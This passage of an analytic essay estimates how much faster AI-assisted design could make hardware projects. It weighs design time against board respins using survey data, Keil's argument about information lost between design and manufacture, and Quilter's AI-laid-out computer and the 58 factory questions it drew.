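An average of 2.9 respins means almost four orders, one more than in the 12-week example. Design may also take longer than six weeks. An undated Siemens survey found that companies took about three months to get from a finished schematic to manufacturing release. With 13 weeks of design and four two-week orders, a project would take 21 weeks. Designing ten times faster would cut this to 9.3 weeks, making the project 2.3 times faster. If the board also worked the first time, the project would take 3.3 weeks, making it 6.4 times faster. This is only a rough check because the surveys covered different companies, but the pattern is the same as in the 12-week example.

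The board maker Sierra Circuits argues that design has limited speed more than fabrication has. These figures support that view for past projects, since design takes 13 of the 21 weeks. If design becomes ten times faster, however, the orders take eight of the remaining 9.3 weeks.

For a simple device, software can take more work than everything else combined. In *Hardware is not so hard*, Weinberger (2026) describes developing a recorder that plugs into a digital piano. The software ran to about 200,000 lines and took over three years to write, without help from language models. The hardware went smoothly, and Weinberger assembled the first 500 units by hand in four days. If software takes 90% of the time on such a project, writing it ten times faster makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast. But Weinberger deliberately kept the hardware simple, with one board, one screw and no USB-C. Weinberger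 thinks a device ten times as complex would not have gone so smoothly.

### Keil's argument about lost information

Keil expects AI systems to become better than people at designing hardware soon, perhaps very soon, but thinks they will still have a lot of work to do afterwards, because information gets lost in both directions between the computer and the physical world. It is hard to "write" a design into matter accurately, as with the spacers that all passed inspection but jammed. It is also hard to "read" the state of the result back into a computer, as with Molloy's cut-off voltage reading.

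Keil describes four levels of difficulty, numbered like university courses:

- **101, bought parts.** The designer has to find parts that work together and get them delivered. In 2006, SpaceX had to delay a rocket test because the capacitor it needed was in stock only at a shop about 6,000 miles away.
- **201, custom parts.** A machinist turns the design into instructions for a machine and chooses the metal, the clamps and the cutters, which introduces variation.
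- **301, complex assemblies.** Small errors in the parts add up, and teams that make different parts have to agree on requirements and delivery dates.
- **401, outside suppliers.** The product also depends on parts or whole assemblies from other companies.

Losing information is a different problem from having to wait, but the two multiply:

waiting time = number of attempts × time per attempt

A part that differs from its design may need another attempt, and each attempt tends to take longer at the higher levels because more people and companies are involved. A better designer can reduce the number of attempts by allowing for such differences in advance, but has little control over how long a supplier takes.

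Some delays have nothing to do with physics. Keil's first drone took eight months, including about one month for delivery and four in which Keil forgot about the parts. Keil then set the drone on fire, rebuilt it, crashed it into a neighbour's roof and only afterwards downloaded a flight simulator. An agent could have reminded Keil about the parts and suggested using a simulator before flying.

The essay appeared in the newsletter of a16z, an investment firm that backs technology companies. Its examples are real, but it doesn't measure how much time each level adds. Its argument is also weaker if better designers need far fewer attempts. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, distinguishes an AI system that gets something right on the first try from one that gets there by trial and error. The difference is small when a compiler returns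 detailed errors in milliseconds, but enormous when each test has to be ordered from a laboratory.

### Project Speedrun

Quilter, the company that criticised OpenAI's board-layout video, has tried to show that hardware can work the first time. In 2025, its software laid out a small Linux computer, a copy of a reference design by the chip maker NXP. The computer has 843 components on two boards: a module with the processor and memory, and a larger baseboard with the connectors. Quilter's software uses reinforcement learning and isn't a coding agent, but the project shows how much a schedule can shrink when layout is faster.

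Quilter's *Project Speedrun* compares the engineer's working time with quotes for doing the layout by hand.

| Board | Quoted for manual layout | Engineer's cleanup with Quilter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard | 238 hours | 12 hours | 20 |
| Processor module | 190 hours | 26.5 hours | 7 |
| Both | 428 hours | 38.5 hours | 11 |

The 38.5 hours cover only the cleanup after the software's 27-hour run. Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) explains that before the run, engineers had to mark the important signals in the schematic, place the connectors and decide roughly where each group of components would go. The time quoted for manual layout is also only a prediction, because nobody did the layout by hand to measure it.

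The saving looks smaller in calendar time. Manual layout would have taken about 43 working days according to the quotes, and Quilter took about a week, so layout was nearly nine times as fast. But Sierra Circuits then took three days to fabricate the baseboard and three more to assemble it. With those six days included, the total drops from 49 days to 11, which is about 4.5 times as fast. The processor module took longer to make, so the gain for the whole computer was smaller still.

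In an announcement published by the trade site I-Connect007, Quilter promises each engineer 52 designs a year, compared with four for a whole team. An engineer might finish 52 layouts, but if each version depends on tests of the previous one, an 11-day cycle allows only about 23 a year, before adding the time the tests take. Quilter sells the software, and the announcement's outside endorsement comes from Tony Fadell, who worked on the iPod and has invested in the company.

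The computer started the first time it was switched on, and it ran video, networking and graphics together without crashing. Sierra made ten of each board, and every pair worked, which is better evidence of consistency than a single prototype. The boards are also much denser than Svensson's.

But Quilter had already built both boards once from NXP's human-made layout. Quilter (2025) acknowledges that this confirmed that the circuit and the parts worked and taught the team how to load the software. The project therefore needed two rounds of boards, and only the layout was new in the second. A company with a new circuit couldn't rule out faults in the circuit or parts in advance. Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) also lists tests still to be done, including radio interference, prolonged heat and long-term reliability. One computer has since run for three months without restarting.

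### Fifty-eight questions from the factory

Between the finished layout and the finished boards, Sierra's reviewers raised 58 questions. Quilter's *Manufacturing an AI-Designed Motherboard* (2026), which one of Sierra's executives co-wrote, sorts them into four groups:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Whether the factory's process could make the design | 10 |
| Missing or unclear manufacturing documents | 18 |
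| Assembly, such as which way round a part goes | 17 |
| Parts lists, substitutes and shortages | 13 |

Most of the ten questions about the physical design came from a misunderstanding. Quilter had a quote for Sierra's finest process, but the reviewers checked the boards against the rules for the standard one. For example, a drill can wander by 2 mils (thousandths of an inch), the copper layers can shift by another 2, and the edge of the finished hole can be off by 1.5. These errors can add up to 5.5 mils, but Quilter's layout left only 3.5 mils between the hole and the nearest copper. Laser drilling solved the problem but added manufacturing steps and a longer wait.

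Quilter and Sierra conclude that the automatic layout caused no more trouble than a human one would have. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but the breakdown makes it plausible. It also shows that layout software leaves a lot of office work undone. Many of the other 48 questions involved comparing a parts list with a datasheet or finding contradictions between documents, which a language model might do well. According to the article, though, most of the knowledge that resolved the questions isn't written down, and designers pick it up over years of working with factories.

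### Can better simulation save the extra orders?

Simulation should reduce respins by catching faults before a board is ordered. Lifecycle Insights' *The 2021 Shift-Left Strategy for Electronics Benchmark Report* (2021) compared companies by how many such practices they used, including digital prototyping and the reuse of proven circuits. Companies that used the most averaged 5.5 respins or prototypes per project, compared with about 6.2 for those that used the fewest. At two weeks each, the difference is about ten days per project. These averages are higher than 2.9 partly because they include prototypes of systems with several boards.

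An 11% reduction is modest, and we can't tell from the survey whether the practices caused it. Agents might use simulation more thoroughly than busy engineers do, since they can run it after every change, but they would still need accurate inputs. For example, impedance affects how well a circuit board's traces carry fast signals. Some outer traces on Quilter's processor module had a target impedance of 50 ohms, but Sierra's figure for the traces it could make was 62 ohms. Such differences arise partly because material datasheets don't show how much resin squeezes out when the factory presses the layers together. The module tolerated the error, but another design might not have.

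Chip designers have even more reason to simulate, because correcting a finished chip means manufacturing it again. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which surveyed 320 people working on chips, found that testing designs before manufacture takes about half of project time. Yet only 5% of the chip respondents reported that their first chip was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical level at about 30%, although the survey has since changed how it recruits participants.

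Siemens warns against blaming a single cause. The chips have become more complicated, and many respondents work on processors and AI accelerators. Similarly, if agents make boards easier to get right, companies may attempt more difficult boards and still need three orders.

Claude Fable 5.2's three prototypes are more hopeful because their circuits needed no fixes after manufacture. If a model could do that regularly, the gain in the 12-week example would be 4.6-fold instead of 1.8-fold. Three boards are too few to show that it can do so regularly, and the example leaves out certification.

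None of these time savings comes from a team that timed similar hardware projects before and after it began using agents. KUKA's reported 45% reduction in PLC programming work comes closer, but covers only one part of a project. If that part takes four weeks of a six-month job, the saving is less than two weeks, or about 7% of the schedule. A useful study would record when each design was finished, when the boards arrived and why each version failed. Researchers could then separate the time agents save on computer work from the time they save by avoiding another board order.
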